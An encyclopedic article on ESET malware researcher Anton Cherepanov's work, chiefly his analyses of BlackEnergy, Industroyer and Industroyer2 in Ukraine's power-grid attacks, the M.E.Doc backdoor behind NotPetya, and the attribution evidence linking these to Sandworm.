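# Anton Cherepanov's malware research at ESET, from BlackEnergy to PromptLock

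## Cherepanov's role at ESET and how he finds malware

Anton Cherepanov is a senior malware researcher at ESET, a Slovak antivirus and security software company. He takes malicious programs apart to work out what they do, and publishes the results. Much of his best-known work concerns Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence. He analysed BlackEnergy and Industroyer, which Sandworm used against Ukraine's power grid, and the backdoor (hidden code that gives an attacker continuing access to a computer) that spread NotPetya in 2017. In August 2025 he and a colleague, Peter Strýček, announced PromptLock as the first known AI-powered ransomware (malware that encrypts or steals files so that attackers can demand payment). PromptLock turned out to be a proof of concept that researchers at New York University had written to show that such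 malware was possible, not to use in real attacks.

WeLiveSecurity's *Anton Cherepanov*, his author page on ESET's research blog, lists his education as a "Specialist degree in IT", a first degree from a Russian university that usually takes five years. He graduated from South Ural State University in 2009, according to the speaker notes for Lipovsky and Cherepanov's conference talk *Back in BlackEnergy* (2014). Neither his author page nor his conference biographies give the year he joined ESET, but he was there by 1 May 2013, the date of his first article. He was a malware researcher in 2014 and a senior malware researcher by the summer of 2017. Earlier speaker biographies mention only analysing threats among his duties, while a later one, on InfoconDB's *Anton Cherepanov*, lists hunting for threats first and then analysing them.

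### From a suspicious file to a published report

Malware research starts with a sample, a malicious file that a researcher can take apart. Antivirus companies get samples from their customers' machines, from victims who ask for help and from one another. They also get them from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file for many antivirus engines to scan. In an interview with ESET about PromptLock, Cherepanov called VirusTotal one of the company's key sources. He said he goes through new uploads as part of his daily job, looking for "novel or undetected threats".

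No one could open all of those files by hand. According to press coverage of the PromptLock find, custom detection rules flag files for him. A detection rule describes features that a suspicious file might have, and a computer checks each new file against it. VirusTotal runs one such service, Livehunt, for which researchers write rules in a language called YARA. Some rules look for a phrase or a stretch of code inside the file. Others look at what the file did when VirusTotal ran it in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records the behaviour of whatever runs on it. According to VirusTotal's *Process trees in Livehunt* (2026), a rule could already pick out files that caused two particular Windows tools to run, and since October 2026 it can also require that one of the tools launched the other. This helps because many ordinary Windows tools look innocent until one sees what started them.

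A file from VirusTotal comes with very little history. The person who uploaded it may be a victim, a cautious system administrator, another researcher, or the program's author checking whether antivirus engines catch it, so a researcher who finds it there may not know whether anyone ever used it. Cherepanov found PromptLock on VirusTotal.

The next step is reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form, without its source code. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor, and discards most of what made it readable, such as the comments and often the names. The researcher uses other software to turn the instructions back into something legible, and usually also runs the sample on an isolated machine to see which files it touches and which servers it contacts. Small details left in a sample can be important.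 In 2018 Cherepanov found that an espionage group active in East Asia had signed its Plead malware with certificates stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies, one of them D-Link. Companies use code-signing certificates to show that software comes from them, so the stolen ones made the malware look like a legitimate product.

Once the researcher understands the sample, the antivirus company names the malware and adds a rule to its products so that they recognise the file and related files. ESET's names give the kind of system first and then the malware family, as in Win32/Corkow. The company usually then publishes an article explaining how the malware works. ESET also keeps a public repository of technical traces, such as file fingerprints and server addresses, that other defenders can search for on their own networks. Researchers present the bigger cases at conferences, where competitors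 and the security staff of possible targets can ask questions.

Cherepanov and his colleague Robert Lipovsky acknowledged a limit of this method in an interview about Industroyer on the Swedish podcast Säkerhetspodcasten, *Om Industroyer med Anton Cherepanov och Robert Lipovský* (2017). Asked whether one part of the malware had made the blackout of December 2016 worse, they answered that it was hard to say, because "we analyzed the malware and we were not in that ...". They also did not know how the malware had got into the network. They could describe what the program was capable of, but what it had done to the power supply was a question for people who had been on site.

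His claims therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. Anyone with a copy of a file can check what it does. Attributing an attack to a named hacking group or a state requires inference from shared code, reused servers and the choice of victims. A claim that something is the first of its kind depends on whether anyone else has found an earlier example, which reverse engineering cannot establish.

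### Discoveries from 2013 to 2025

Cherepanov had 36 articles on WeLiveSecurity, ESET's research blog, at the start of December 2026. The early ones are largely about crime. He and Lipovsky reported that Corkow, a trojan (malware that poses as something harmless) aimed at corporate banking customers, infected several thousand users in 2013, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. Brolux targeted online banking users in Japan in 2015. He soon spent as much time on espionage. In 2014 he and Lipovsky wrote about spying on military targets in Afghanistan and Tajikistan, and in 2015 they wrote about Potao, a toolkit that attackers used against high-value targets in Ukraine, Russia and Belarus. In 2016, writing alone, he described malware that had been active since 2012 and had targeted only Libya.

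In several later cases, attackers exploited people's trust in ordinary software. In November 2020, Cherepanov and Peter Kálnai reported a supply-chain attack in South Korea, meaning one that reaches its victims through software or updates they already trust. The attackers were Lazarus, a group that the US government ties to North Korea, and they exploited WIZVERA VeraPort, a program that many South Koreans have installed because banking and government websites ask for it. In 2018, the two researchers had described Lazarus's attack on a casino in Central America with KillDisk, a wiper, which is malware built to destroy data and sometimes disguised as ransomware. In a 2019 case, attackers who controlled victims' routers delivered the Plead malware by tampering with the traffic of ASUS WebStorage, a legitimate storage program, on its way to the user. This was not quite a supply-chain attack,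 because ASUS's own software was genuine.

Between 2020 and 2022 he also worked on malware for machines that get less attention than the office PC:

- CDRThief (September 2020) attacks Linux systems that route telephone calls over the internet. Its name refers to call detail records, the logs of who rang whom and for how long. He published this one alone.
- With Zuzana Hromcová he wrote a study of malware for IIS, Microsoft's web server software (August 2021). Malware of this type installs itself as an extension of the server, where it can read or alter the traffic that passes through.
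- ESPecter (October 2021, with Martin Smolár) is a bootkit, malware that loads before the operating system and so before most security software. Nobody had documented it publicly, though its roots went back to at least 2012.
- DazzleSpy (January 2022, with Marc-Etienne M.Léveillé) spied on Mac users. The attackers had broken into the website of a pro-democracy radio station in Hong Kong, and the site then infected visitors through a flaw in Apple's Safari browser.

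Cherepanov has repeatedly written about zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker has a fix. He wrote about one in Firefox in 2015. In May 2018, he described on WeLiveSecurity a single sample that combined two, and in 2019 he wrote about one in Windows. The most consequential for ordinary users was probably the one in WinRAR, a widely used file-compression program, which he reported with Strýček and Damien Schaeffer in August 2025. A doctored archive could put files in places on the computer that the user had not chosen. RomCom, a group ESET describes as Russia-aligned, was already using the flaw.

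In December 2025 he and Strýček introduced LongNosedGoblin, ESET's name for a group that spied on governments in Southeast Asia and Japan. Once inside a network, the group spread its tools through Group Policy, the Windows feature that administrators use to apply settings to every machine at once. ESET calls the group China-aligned, which is a weaker claim than saying that a government ran the operation.

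### Co-authors and conference talks

Cherepanov wrote 14 of the 36 articles alone and 22 with co-authors. Half of the 28 articles he published up to September 2020 were solo, and all eight since then have had at least one co-author. Lipovsky, who has worked at ESET since 2007 and by 2017 led its malware research team in Bratislava, co-wrote eight of the joint articles, dating from 2014 to 2018. Strýček co-wrote four, which are all the articles Cherepanov has published since August 2025. The latest, on a backdoor named MythicRatatoskr, came out in October 2026.

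The article count also misses some of his work. It includes no articles between January 2022 and August 2025, but in the summer of 2022 he gave a talk in Las Vegas on Industroyer2, a successor to Industroyer.

Cherepanov has usually presented at conferences with Lipovsky. They spoke three times at Virus Bulletin, the antivirus industry's annual conference. Their 2014 talk covered BlackEnergy attacks in Ukraine and Poland. They returned to the subject in *BlackEnergy* (2016), after the malware had featured in the attack that cut off electricity in Ukraine in December 2015, and presented *Industroyer* in October 2017. The 2017 programme also lists the CARO Workshop, PHDays and ZeroNights among the events where Cherepanov had already presented research.

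The Industroyer research was first presented live that July at Black Hat USA, one of the largest security conferences. *Industroyer/Crashoverride* (Cherepanov and Miller, 2017) was presented by Cherepanov and Lipovsky from ESET and by Robert M. Lee, Ben Miller and Joe Slowik from Dragos, an American company that specialises in industrial control systems, the computers and devices that run physical equipment such as electrical substations. Cherepanov and Lipovsky gave the talk again in October at a conference on industrial control system security in Stockholm, and the 2017 archive of CODE BLUE, a conference in Tokyo, also lists them. In August 2022, Victor Zhora, then deputy head of the Ukrainian government service that protects state communications, joined them for the Industroyer2 talk at Black Hat USA. ESET (2022) announced that no Ukrainian government representative had taken part in such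 a prominent security conference before.

### ESET's commercial interest

ESET sells security products to households and businesses, and it publishes Cherepanov's research on its website, where the menus link to those products. The company has combined research and sales from the beginning. According to ESET, its co-founders Miroslav Trnka and Peter Paško found one of the world's first computer viruses in 1987, named it Vienna and wrote a program to detect it. Cherepanov's striking discoveries also bring the company press coverage that it would otherwise have to pay for.

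Sometimes the publicity is quite open. When the Industroyer talk took place at Black Hat, ESET (2017) put out a press release about a "packed room" and "groundbreaking research". The company's interview with Cherepanov about PromptLock includes the question of whether ESET's products could stop it. (He answered in general terms: robust security products could flag the program's main files.)

None of this shows that the technical work is unsound. A security company also has commercial reasons to be accurate, since its rivals can examine the same files and have reason to correct its mistakes. ESET gave the Industroyer sample to Dragos before publishing, and Dragos did its own analysis of the parts that act on electrical equipment. The desire for publicity is more likely to affect ESET's superlatives. In June 2017, ESET called Industroyer the "biggest threat to industrial control systems since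 Stuxnet", the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and became public in 2010. Readers can check ESET's account of Industroyer's code against the one from Dragos, but the code alone can't establish that it was the biggest threat.

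## Malware against Ukraine's power grid: BlackEnergy and Industroyer

### BlackEnergy and the blackout of December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies, in some places for around six hours. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), which gives those figures, calls it the first known cyberattack to disrupt an electric grid. The attackers had got into the companies' office networks with BlackEnergy, a trojan that Cherepanov and Lipovsky had been studying since at least 2014.

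The first version of BlackEnergy, from 2007, was for sale on underground forums, and criminals used it to knock websites offline and steal from online bank accounts. A 2010 rewrite let its operators add modules for different jobs. Spies then began using it too, while criminals continued to use it. Cherepanov and Lipovsky therefore thought that several groups probably had BlackEnergy, so finding it on a computer did not by itself show who had put it there.

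The group that Cherepanov and Lipovsky followed repeatedly targeted Ukraine. In May 2014 it emailed energy companies and others, posing as Ukraine's Ministry of Industrial Policy, and asked them to check whether their passwords were on an attached list. The attachment contained BlackEnergy. In August it sent out a PowerPoint file named "blood donation" in Ukrainian, which exploited a flaw that Microsoft had not yet fixed. ESET and another security company, iSIGHT Partners, both reported the flaw to Microsoft. Some of the group's emails in February 2015 carried no malware, only a link to an image on the attackers' server, which let them see who had opened the message. Cherepanov and Lipovsky guessed that the attackers were counting how many people opened the emails before sending malware.

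On 3 January, eleven days after the blackout, ESET (2016) published Cherepanov's analysis of the attacks. He found that the attackers had used BlackEnergy to deliver a wiper, KillDisk. They had already used KillDisk against Ukrainian news companies around the local elections in November 2015. That version tried to destroy more than 4,000 types of file, while the one at the power companies targeted only 35. But the newer version could wait for a set time before acting, and it erased Windows' event logs. It also shut down and overwrote a program that Cherepanov said, based on its name, could be either industrial control software or a tool for connecting older equipment to a network. On one server, he found a remote-login program with a password the attackers had added so that they could return.

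By October 2016, Cherepanov and Lipovsky had concluded that the attackers probably cut the power by hand rather than with BlackEnergy, though they had "definitely" used BlackEnergy to prepare. In one case, the attackers took over an operator's computer through Radmin, a remote-control program already on the network, and switched off the power as if they were the operator. The times of incoming connections in Radmin's log matched the time of the outage. The two researchers had also collected 20 files of BlackEnergy modules from victims, including energy companies, and expected to find a module for attacking control systems, but found none. Five of the files were empty, and the rest held tools for jobs such as stealing passwords, recording keystrokes and exploring networks.

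Dragos also concluded that people disconnected the substations with the utilities' own software, while malware gave them access and slowed the repairs. KillDisk wiped Windows computers, and the attackers loaded harmful software onto some of the devices that connected substation equipment to the network, ruining them. Some places went without automated control for up to a year.

In an early remark, from a press release that Key Communications (2016) reposted, Cherepanov said that the attackers' tools were "theoretically capable of shutting down critical systems". KillDisk could stop control software, but no one has shown that it cut the power anywhere, so the remark now seems a little overstated, though he was right to qualify it with "theoretically".

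### Industroyer and its parts

Almost exactly a year later, around midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers opened the circuit breakers at a substation north of Kyiv that belonged to Ukrenergo, the national grid operator. Part of the city lost power for about an hour. OT Security Notes (2026) puts the loss at about 200 megawatts, a fifth of Kyiv's consumption. The number of customers affected is less certain. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) gives 225,000, but that appears to be the figure for the 2015 outage, and Dragos gave none.

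ESET published Cherepanov's white paper on the malware, *Win32/Industroyer*, on 12 June 2017 (Cherepanov, 2017). It described a set of programs that attackers could use together. The main backdoor received the attackers' commands over the internet through a relay computer inside the victim's network. The relay's address was fixed in the code, so Cherepanov inferred that the attackers had built the backdoor for one particular organisation. A second backdoor served as a backup in case someone found the first. It was a working copy of Notepad, the Windows text editor, with hidden code that ran whenever a user opened it.

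The launcher worked as a timer, and the samples Cherepanov analyzed contained two dates, 17 and 20 December 2016. When the date came, the launcher started one of the payloads, the parts that acted on the electrical equipment, and one or two hours later it started the data wiper.

A circuit breaker in a substation does the same thing as one in a house: when it opens, the current stops. Operators in a control room open and close it by sending messages to a controller in the substation. Each message names a numbered point on the device and the state it should take, in a format that the equipment expects, which engineers call a protocol. Industroyer had a payload for each of four protocols:

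- IEC 60870-5-101 carries commands over a serial cable. The payload shut down the operators' own control program, held on to the serial ports so that no other program could use them, and switched a range of points off, on and off again.
- IEC 60870-5-104 carries the same commands over an ordinary computer network. If the attackers knew which points they wanted, the payload repeated its command to them without end. Otherwise it could try a range of points first and keep the ones that responded.
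- IEC 61850 lets substation equipment from different manufacturers work together. This payload could search the network for suitable devices by itself, then look for the settings that control breakers and switches.
- OPC DA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial programs. The payload looked for names that Cherepanov recognised from products of the engineering company ABB.

The endless repetition matters because an operator who notices an open breaker will try to close it. According to Dragos, the payload would then open it again, and the utility would have to send a crew to the substation to cut the connection and operate the equipment by hand.

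The wiper made recovery harder by preventing Windows from restarting and by overwriting files, including some in which ABB's software stores a substation's configuration. Cherepanov also described two other tools, one that mapped the network and one that could freeze a type of Siemens protective relay, a device that opens a breaker automatically when the current becomes dangerous. He gave the relay tool only two short paragraphs at the end of the paper, but it later became central to the argument over what the attackers had wanted.

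Industroyer's payloads were new in sending commands directly to the grid's equipment. The protocols they used date from a time when engineers expected industrial networks to stay isolated, and they included no authentication, so a device carried out any correctly written command, whoever had sent it. The attackers did not have to find a flaw in the protocols, because Industroyer used them "in the way they were designed to be used" (ESET, 2017). A utility could install the patch Siemens had released for its relays in 2015, but it could not fix the protocols' lack of authentication by installing an update. In 2015 the attackers had needed people to operate each company's control system, whereas with Industroyer they could program the steps once and set a timer to run them.

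Cherepanov wrote that once an intruder is inside a network that uses these protocols, the owner should consider it "game over". Dragos disagreed, calling the grid "entirely defensible" as long as people were watching the network for unusual commands. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it had an interest in making this claim, but later evidence supports it. The attackers spent more than two weeks inside Ukrenergo's control network before the blackout and left plenty of traces.

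### The link to the blackout of 2016

In June 2017, Cherepanov wrote that Industroyer was "a very probable explanation" for the Kyiv blackout, but that this was unconfirmed and the investigation was still going on. He thought it probable because the malware could do what had happened in Kyiv and one of its activation dates was the day of the blackout. He did not claim that the attackers of 2015 had written Industroyer. He saw no code in common between it and BlackEnergy, and he and Lipovsky did not report a link between Industroyer and NotPetya until 2018.

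Dragos was more definite, stating "high confidence" that attackers had used this malware in the blackout. It named the malware CRASHOVERRIDE, after the word "crash" in several parts of the code. But its report was not a fully independent check. On 8 June, ESET had sent Dragos the digital fingerprints of some of the files and part of its analysis, and asked it to vouch for the findings to journalists who were already preparing stories. Dragos had four days, in which it found its own copies of the main backdoor, the launcher, the wiper and one of the four payloads. It confirmed only that the other three payloads existed, and relied on ESET for what they did.

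*Anatomy of an attack* (Slowik, 2018) drew on better evidence, the logs and files that investigators had recovered from Ukrenergo. They showed that the explanation Cherepanov considered probable was right. The attackers may have sent their first phishing emails as early as January 2016, and they were in the office network by October. On 1 December they created two accounts on a machine that gave them access to the control network. In mid-December they tried one administrator's password on more than 100 computers, and on 16 and 17 December they copied Industroyer's payloads to their chosen machines.

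Cherepanov had written that the attackers used Industroyer's main backdoor to control all the other components, but the logs cast doubt on this. Slowik found the backdoor on Ukrenergo's computers, but no sign that anyone had used it to launch the attack. The attackers had moved through the network with stolen passwords and ordinary Windows commands. Slowik's records had gaps, so he could not rule the backdoor out, but he thought it had been unnecessary. If Cherepanov was wrong, the mistake was easy to make from malware samples alone.

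ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) says that the company's researchers "revealed" in 2017 that Industroyer "was responsible" for the blackout. Their 2017 claim was more cautious, although by 2022 there was good reason to believe that Industroyer was responsible.

### What the attackers were after

The attack cut power for an hour in the middle of a December night, a small effect for so much work. Slowik called the direct effects "rather unimpressive". ESET wrote in 2017 that experts regarded the attack as a large-scale test, and Dragos also thought much of it looked like a proof of concept.

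In 2019, Dragos revised its view and argued that the blackout was only the first step of an attack on the equipment that protects the grid. Greenberg (2019), in *New clues show how Russia's grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*, described the sequence that Slowik and his colleagues had reconstructed from Ukrenergo's network logs. The attackers first opened every circuit breaker in the substation. An hour later they wiped its computers, so that the staff could no longer see the state of the equipment. They then used the Siemens tool against four of the substation's protective relays.

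Dragos read this as a trap for the people restoring power. Engineers in a hurry would close the breakers by hand, without knowing that the relays were off. If too much current then flowed through a transformer or a line, nothing would cut it off, and it could wreck equipment and injure people nearby. Because large transformers take a long time to replace, Dragos thought the outage could have lasted months.

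The Siemens tool failed because it sent its messages to the wrong addresses. Greenberg reported that Dragos could not quite explain this, but Slowik had already attributed it in 2018 to a programming mistake that reversed the addresses. The engineers may also have restored the power before the attackers reached that stage. The blackout was smaller than the attackers had planned. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, they tried to disrupt hundreds of control systems but did not reach them all.

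The order of events comes from logs, but the purpose of the attack on the relays is an inference. It is hard to see why anyone would target them after the power was already off unless they wanted to do harm when it came back. Dragos acknowledged that it did not have a full picture of Ukrenergo's safety systems, and that backup relays might have prevented the damage even if the tool had worked.

### The Stuxnet comparison

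In a headline, ESET called Industroyer the "biggest threat" since Stuxnet. That claim can be read in several ways, some better supported than others. The white paper does not mention Stuxnet.

The claim was fair if it was about purpose. By Dragos's count in June 2017, Industroyer was the fourth piece of malware made for industrial control systems and the second, after Stuxnet, built and used to disrupt a physical process. The two in between, Havex and an earlier version of BlackEnergy, were mainly for spying. Industroyer was also easier to reuse. Stuxnet was designed for one Iranian plant, whereas Dragos thought attackers could use Industroyer immediately against grids in Europe and parts of Asia and the Middle East, and against North American grids after adding one more protocol.

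ESET's claim was less well supported as a judgment of how large the danger was. Dragos expected outages of hours or perhaps a few days, even if attackers hit several sites at once, and called the scenario "not cataclysmic". Its 2019 analysis came closer to ESET's view by raising the possibility of outages lasting months, but only for an attack that had not worked.

ESET made the broadest claim about where attackers could use the malware. It warned in a blog post that they could refit it for other kinds of critical infrastructure and adapt it "to any environment". Cherepanov's white paper makes the much narrower claim that they could adapt it to "any comparable environment". Dragos considered attacks on other industries hypothetical, because the attackers would need both new protocols and an understanding of how a water plant or a gas network works, and they had shown no sign of that understanding.

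Later in 2017, investigators found a rival to Industroyer in Triton, malware that interfered with the systems meant to prevent accidents at a Saudi oil refinery. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* still ranks Industroyer as the most technically sophisticated recorded cyberattack on electrical infrastructure.

### Industroyer2

Sandworm tried again on 8 April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyberattack response team, had found unfamiliar malware at an energy company and asked ESET to analyse it. ESET recognised it as a new version of Industroyer, and the two organisations named it Industroyer2. Victor Zhora, the Ukrainian official who later joined the Black Hat talk, also credited early warnings from ESET and Microsoft, whose products run on many Ukrainian computers. He dated the original break-in to 17 February or earlier, according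 to TechTarget's *Industroyer2* (2022).

The new version was a single program and used only one of the original four protocols, IEC 60870-5-104. ESET had high confidence that its developers had worked from the same source code as the 2016 payload. They had written the addresses of eight devices into the program, so they would have to rebuild it for each new victim. A timestamp dated the file to 23 March, which suggests at least two weeks of planning.

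Just before 6 p.m. local time, wipers started destroying data on the company's Windows, Linux and Solaris computers. The attackers had scheduled Industroyer2 to run at 7:10 p.m. and another wiper to erase it from the same machine ten minutes later. When ESET published its analysis on 12 April, it did not yet know exactly what Industroyer2 would have done to each of the eight devices, or how the attackers had moved from the office network to the control network. In *A Tale of Two Industroyers*, the academics Salazar, Castro and colleagues later studied the first question by building a simulated substation where they could run both versions of the malware and watch what happened to the equipment.

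There was no blackout, but Cherepanov and Lipovsky said at Black Hat USA that August that the wipers had done real damage, more than Industroyer2 had. Lipovsky said that a successful attack could have left more than two million people without power. He credited the energy company's staff and CERT-UA with preventing this, and said the attackers' mistakes had also given the defenders time. Cherepanov said that Industroyer2's settings showed the attackers had planned well ahead, and that they had designed it to disable the protection against circuit-breaker failure on the exact systems this company used.

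Cherepanov and Lipovsky were calmer about Industroyer2 than ESET had been about the first Industroyer in 2017. The abstract of their talk, *Industroyer2* (Cherepanov, 2022), calls the contrast between the first version's sophistication and its one-hour blackout "puzzling", and adds that the second version "didn't even accomplish that". Lipovsky said the threat "shouldn't be hyped" or played down.

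A few months later, in late 2022, Sandworm did cut the power again, at a Ukrainian organisation and without any version of Industroyer. *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology* (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023) reported that the group probably tripped the organisation's circuit breakers with tools already on its control system, much as the attackers of 2015 had done.

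## NotPetya and the evidence that tied the attacks together

### The outbreak of 27 June 2017

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, malware locked computers at Ukrainian banks, newspapers and electricity companies and demanded $300 in bitcoin. Most people call it NotPetya, and ESET calls it Diskcoder.C. It looked like ransomware and used some code from Petya, a real ransomware family, but paying was useless. ESET (2017) found that the attackers had altered Petya's code in a way that prevented them from supplying a working key. Victims could not have typed one in anyway, because the keys contained characters that the ransom screen did not accept.

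Once inside a company, NotPetya spread through the internal network by itself, using stolen Windows passwords and EternalBlue, a way of breaking into unpatched Windows machines. It reached companies abroad through their private connections to branches and partners in Ukraine. ESET thought the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread, though this is a guess that can't be confirmed from the code.

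Ukrainian police confirmed that more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine were affected, according to *The MeDoc Connection* by Talos, Cisco's security research group. CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* cites estimates that NotPetya cost up to $10 billion worldwide. The figures for individual victims are firmer. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), FedEx spent about $400 million on recovery and a large American drug company spent more than $500 million. A hospital group in Pennsylvania lost the use of its cardiology, radiology and surgery systems for about a week.

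### The backdoor in M.E.Doc

Within days, Ukrainian police and several security companies, including ESET, had traced the outbreak to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Talos estimated that 80% of Ukrainian businesses used it. On 30 June, ESET corrected a mistake about XData, a smaller ransomware outbreak that had started in May on computers running M.E.Doc. ESET had assumed that the attackers sent XData through the program's built-in messaging system and that users opened it. After NotPetya, ESET concluded that the attackers had access to the program's update server, where ESET had found a hidden script for controlling the server remotely. But no one had yet published an explanation of how the attackers had used the program's updates to carry out the attack.

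Cherepanov explained it on 4 July in an article for ESET. He had gone through all the M.E.Doc updates of 2017 and compared versions of one module, a 5-megabyte file full of legitimate code. The module was easier to read than most compiled code because M.E.Doc's developers had written it with .NET, a Microsoft framework whose compiled programs keep many of the names that programmers give to their parts. In at least three updates, from 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, the module contained an extra block of code named MeCom, which was missing from eleven updates released between those dates.

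The attackers had attached MeCom to the function that regularly checks for new updates. Cherepanov thought it very unlikely that they could have done this without M.E.Doc's source code. This inference was reasonable but not proof, because the compiled module was readable, which helped him but would also have helped an intruder edit it without the source code. US prosecutors later alleged that the attackers had obtained M.E.Doc's code.

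Every organisation that does business in Ukraine has an identification number, the EDRPOU number, which M.E.Doc stores. The backdoor collected all the numbers it could find, because one copy of the program may handle the accounts of several companies. The attackers could therefore see exactly whose network they had reached and choose whether to spy on that company, sabotage it or leave it alone.

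The attackers also did not need a separate control server, which a defender might have noticed and blocked. The backdoor put the numbers in cookies, small pieces of text that accompany web requests, and sent them to M.E.Doc's official server with the normal update checks. On the network, this looked like an accounting program contacting its developer.

The June version of the backdoor accepted six commands. One of them, which the attackers named AutoPayload, saved a file in the Windows folder, ran it with a standard Windows tool and then tried to overwrite and delete it. NotPetya had started the same way on the first computers it infected, which tied the backdoor to the outbreak.

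Cherepanov also hypothesized that XData had spread so little because most M.E.Doc users no longer had the backdoor when the attackers pushed it out on 18 May. M.E.Doc's developers had released a clean update the day before, perhaps to the attackers' surprise. The dates fit, but he had no other evidence for the hypothesis. He had not examined M.E.Doc's server, and he could not rule out more backdoors elsewhere in the 1.5-gigabyte installation. He also did not know what else the attackers had sent through the known backdoor.

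### What others found, and the Pwnie Award

The Russian antivirus company Doctor Web also found the backdoor and published its analysis, *M.E.Doc backdoor lets cybercriminals access computers* (2017), on the same day as Cherepanov. Its researchers had started from a customer's log, which showed M.E.Doc launching different ransomware on the day of the NotPetya outbreak. They noticed that this ransomware and the M.E.Doc module used the same entry in the Windows registry, where programs keep their settings. They too recognised the command that fitted NotPetya's launch.

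Unlike either company, Talos had access to M.E.Doc itself. Cisco sent two specialists to Ukraine on 29 June, and M.E.Doc gave them its logs and code. They found that someone had logged in with an administrator's stolen password and reconfigured the update server to pass its traffic to a machine that the attackers controlled. Talos saw new organisations become infected only between the first and last errors this caused, at 9:11 and 12:31 UTC on 27 June. Cherepanov had speculated that the attackers ran their own software on M.E.Doc's server to pick out the infected machines, but the logs showed the server relaying requests elsewhere. They also showed the same relaying on 22 June, but Talos had no logs from April or May. Talos confirmed ESET's account of the backdoor and the three updates.

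In NioGuard's *Comparing MEDoc backdoors in 176, 186, and 189 updates* (2017), a researcher who used M.E.Doc compared the three versions a day after Cherepanov's article. The April and May versions sent only the identification numbers. The June version also sent email and proxy passwords, and was the only one with the AutoPayload command. So the attackers seem to have added the ability to launch NotPetya only days before they used it.

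The outbreak apparently made little use of the identification numbers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, NotPetya went to computers that contacted the update server during a period of just over three hours. The attackers gave up a valuable spying tool by doing this. Talos thought, with moderate confidence, that they would not have done so unless they had, or could easily get, other ways into the networks they cared about most.

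That July, Cherepanov collected the 2017 Pwnie Award for Best Backdoor at Black Hat USA. The Pwnies are half-joking prizes the security community gives for achievements and embarrassments. ESET (2017) reported that the award recognised his work in discovering the M.E.Doc backdoor. But Pwnie Awards' *The 2017 Pwnie Winner For Best Backdoor* (2017) lists M.E.Doc as the winner, with the line "Credit: Totally Not Russia", and does not mention Cherepanov. The prize honoured the backdoor and, as a joke, whoever had made it. Cherepanov's discovery was important, but ESET made the award sound more like a research prize than it was.

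### From BlackEnergy to TeleBots

In his article, Cherepanov blamed NotPetya on a group that ESET called TeleBots, relying on an argument from the company's earlier reports. ESET (2016) had introduced the name in December 2016 for attackers who were sabotaging Ukrainian financial institutions. Their main backdoor received commands through the messaging app Telegram, using its feature for automated accounts, or bots.

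ESET thought TeleBots had grown out of the group behind BlackEnergy. Both groups had sent Office documents with malicious macros (small programs that run inside a document), and the macro code matched. Both had finished their attacks with the wiper KillDisk. An attack on Ukrainian energy companies in January 2016 also seemed to connect them. Its emails came from the same mail server as BlackEnergy's, and the attackers had packaged their backdoor the same way TeleBots later did.

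One TeleBots document contained a nickname also used by someone active among Russian-speaking cybercriminals. ESET was more careful with this clue, warning that it could be a coincidence or a false flag, meaning evidence that attackers plant to mislead investigators.

ESET's report of 30 June 2017 connected TeleBots to NotPetya. NotPetya's list of file types to encrypt was very similar to KillDisk's, and TeleBots had already been using fake ransomware. In December 2016 the group had demanded 222 bitcoins, then about $250,000, which suggested that it did not expect anyone to pay. These clues are fairly weak, since anyone with a copy of KillDisk could imitate both the list and the fake ransomware.

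M.E.Doc's update system also appears to have delivered a backdoor that TeleBots used, which is stronger evidence linking the group to NotPetya. Another group could have copied TeleBots' malware, but it would also have needed access to the same update system. On the day of the outbreak, someone changed the internet address of the backdoor's control server to one that leads nowhere on the public internet, which would be a strange coincidence if TeleBots had nothing to do with NotPetya.

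### Exaramel and the link to Industroyer

This left Industroyer, the malware from the 2016 Kyiv blackout. Dragos stated in June 2017, with "high confidence", that the attackers behind it had direct ties to Sandworm. But according to ESET (2018), no one had published concrete evidence of a link until Cherepanov and Lipovsky did so on 11 October 2018.

ESET's researchers linked Industroyer to TeleBots through a new backdoor, Exaramel. ESET had caught TeleBots trying to install it in April 2018 at an organisation that was not an industrial site. To make the link, the researchers had to connect Exaramel to both Industroyer and TeleBots.

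Cherepanov and Lipovsky compared Exaramel's code with that of Industroyer's main backdoor and found that the part that receives commands was very similar, as was the code for six of Exaramel's seven commands. Both backdoors saved command results to a report file in the same way. The attackers had also sorted their victims by antivirus product and disguised both Exaramel and some of the Industroyer backdoors as antivirus services. The main difference was that Exaramel used XML, a common text format, for its settings and messages, while Industroyer's backdoor used its own format. The researchers concluded that Exaramel was an improved version of the Industroyer backdoor.

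The connection to TeleBots came mainly from the tools that accompanied Exaramel, especially CredRaptor, a password stealer that ESET said only TeleBots had used since 2016. Outsiders can compare the two backdoors themselves, but they have to rely more on ESET's word about CredRaptor, because only a company with a wide view of attacks can judge whether anyone else has it. The control servers added little evidence. Exaramel's Windows and Linux versions both used domain names that imitated ESET's, which linked the two versions, but Cherepanov and Lipovsky reported no server in common with Industroyer or NotPetya.

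Similar code suggests that the same developers wrote both programs or that one team had the other's code. It can't show who used the programs or gave the orders. The similarity was to Industroyer's main backdoor, which the attackers may not have needed to cause the blackout.

Cherepanov and Lipovsky considered a false flag, or another group that happened to share the code, and thought both unlikely. They were right to consider a false flag, since US prosecutors later alleged that these same attackers had imitated other groups' malware, including that of Lazarus. Dragos' *Threat Intelligence and the Limits of Malware Analysis Summary* gives another example of uncertain attribution, a 2019 phishing campaign against American utilities that looked like the work of APT10. Dragos thought it too early to tell whether APT10 was repeating its old methods or someone else was copying them.

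A false flag is less plausible with Exaramel, because a forger would have needed to rework Industroyer's backdoor and also have TeleBots' private password stealer. Other investigators later wrote about Exaramel too. Malpedia, a catalogue of malware families, lists a January 2021 report on Sandworm by the French government's cyberattack response team in its Exaramel entry.
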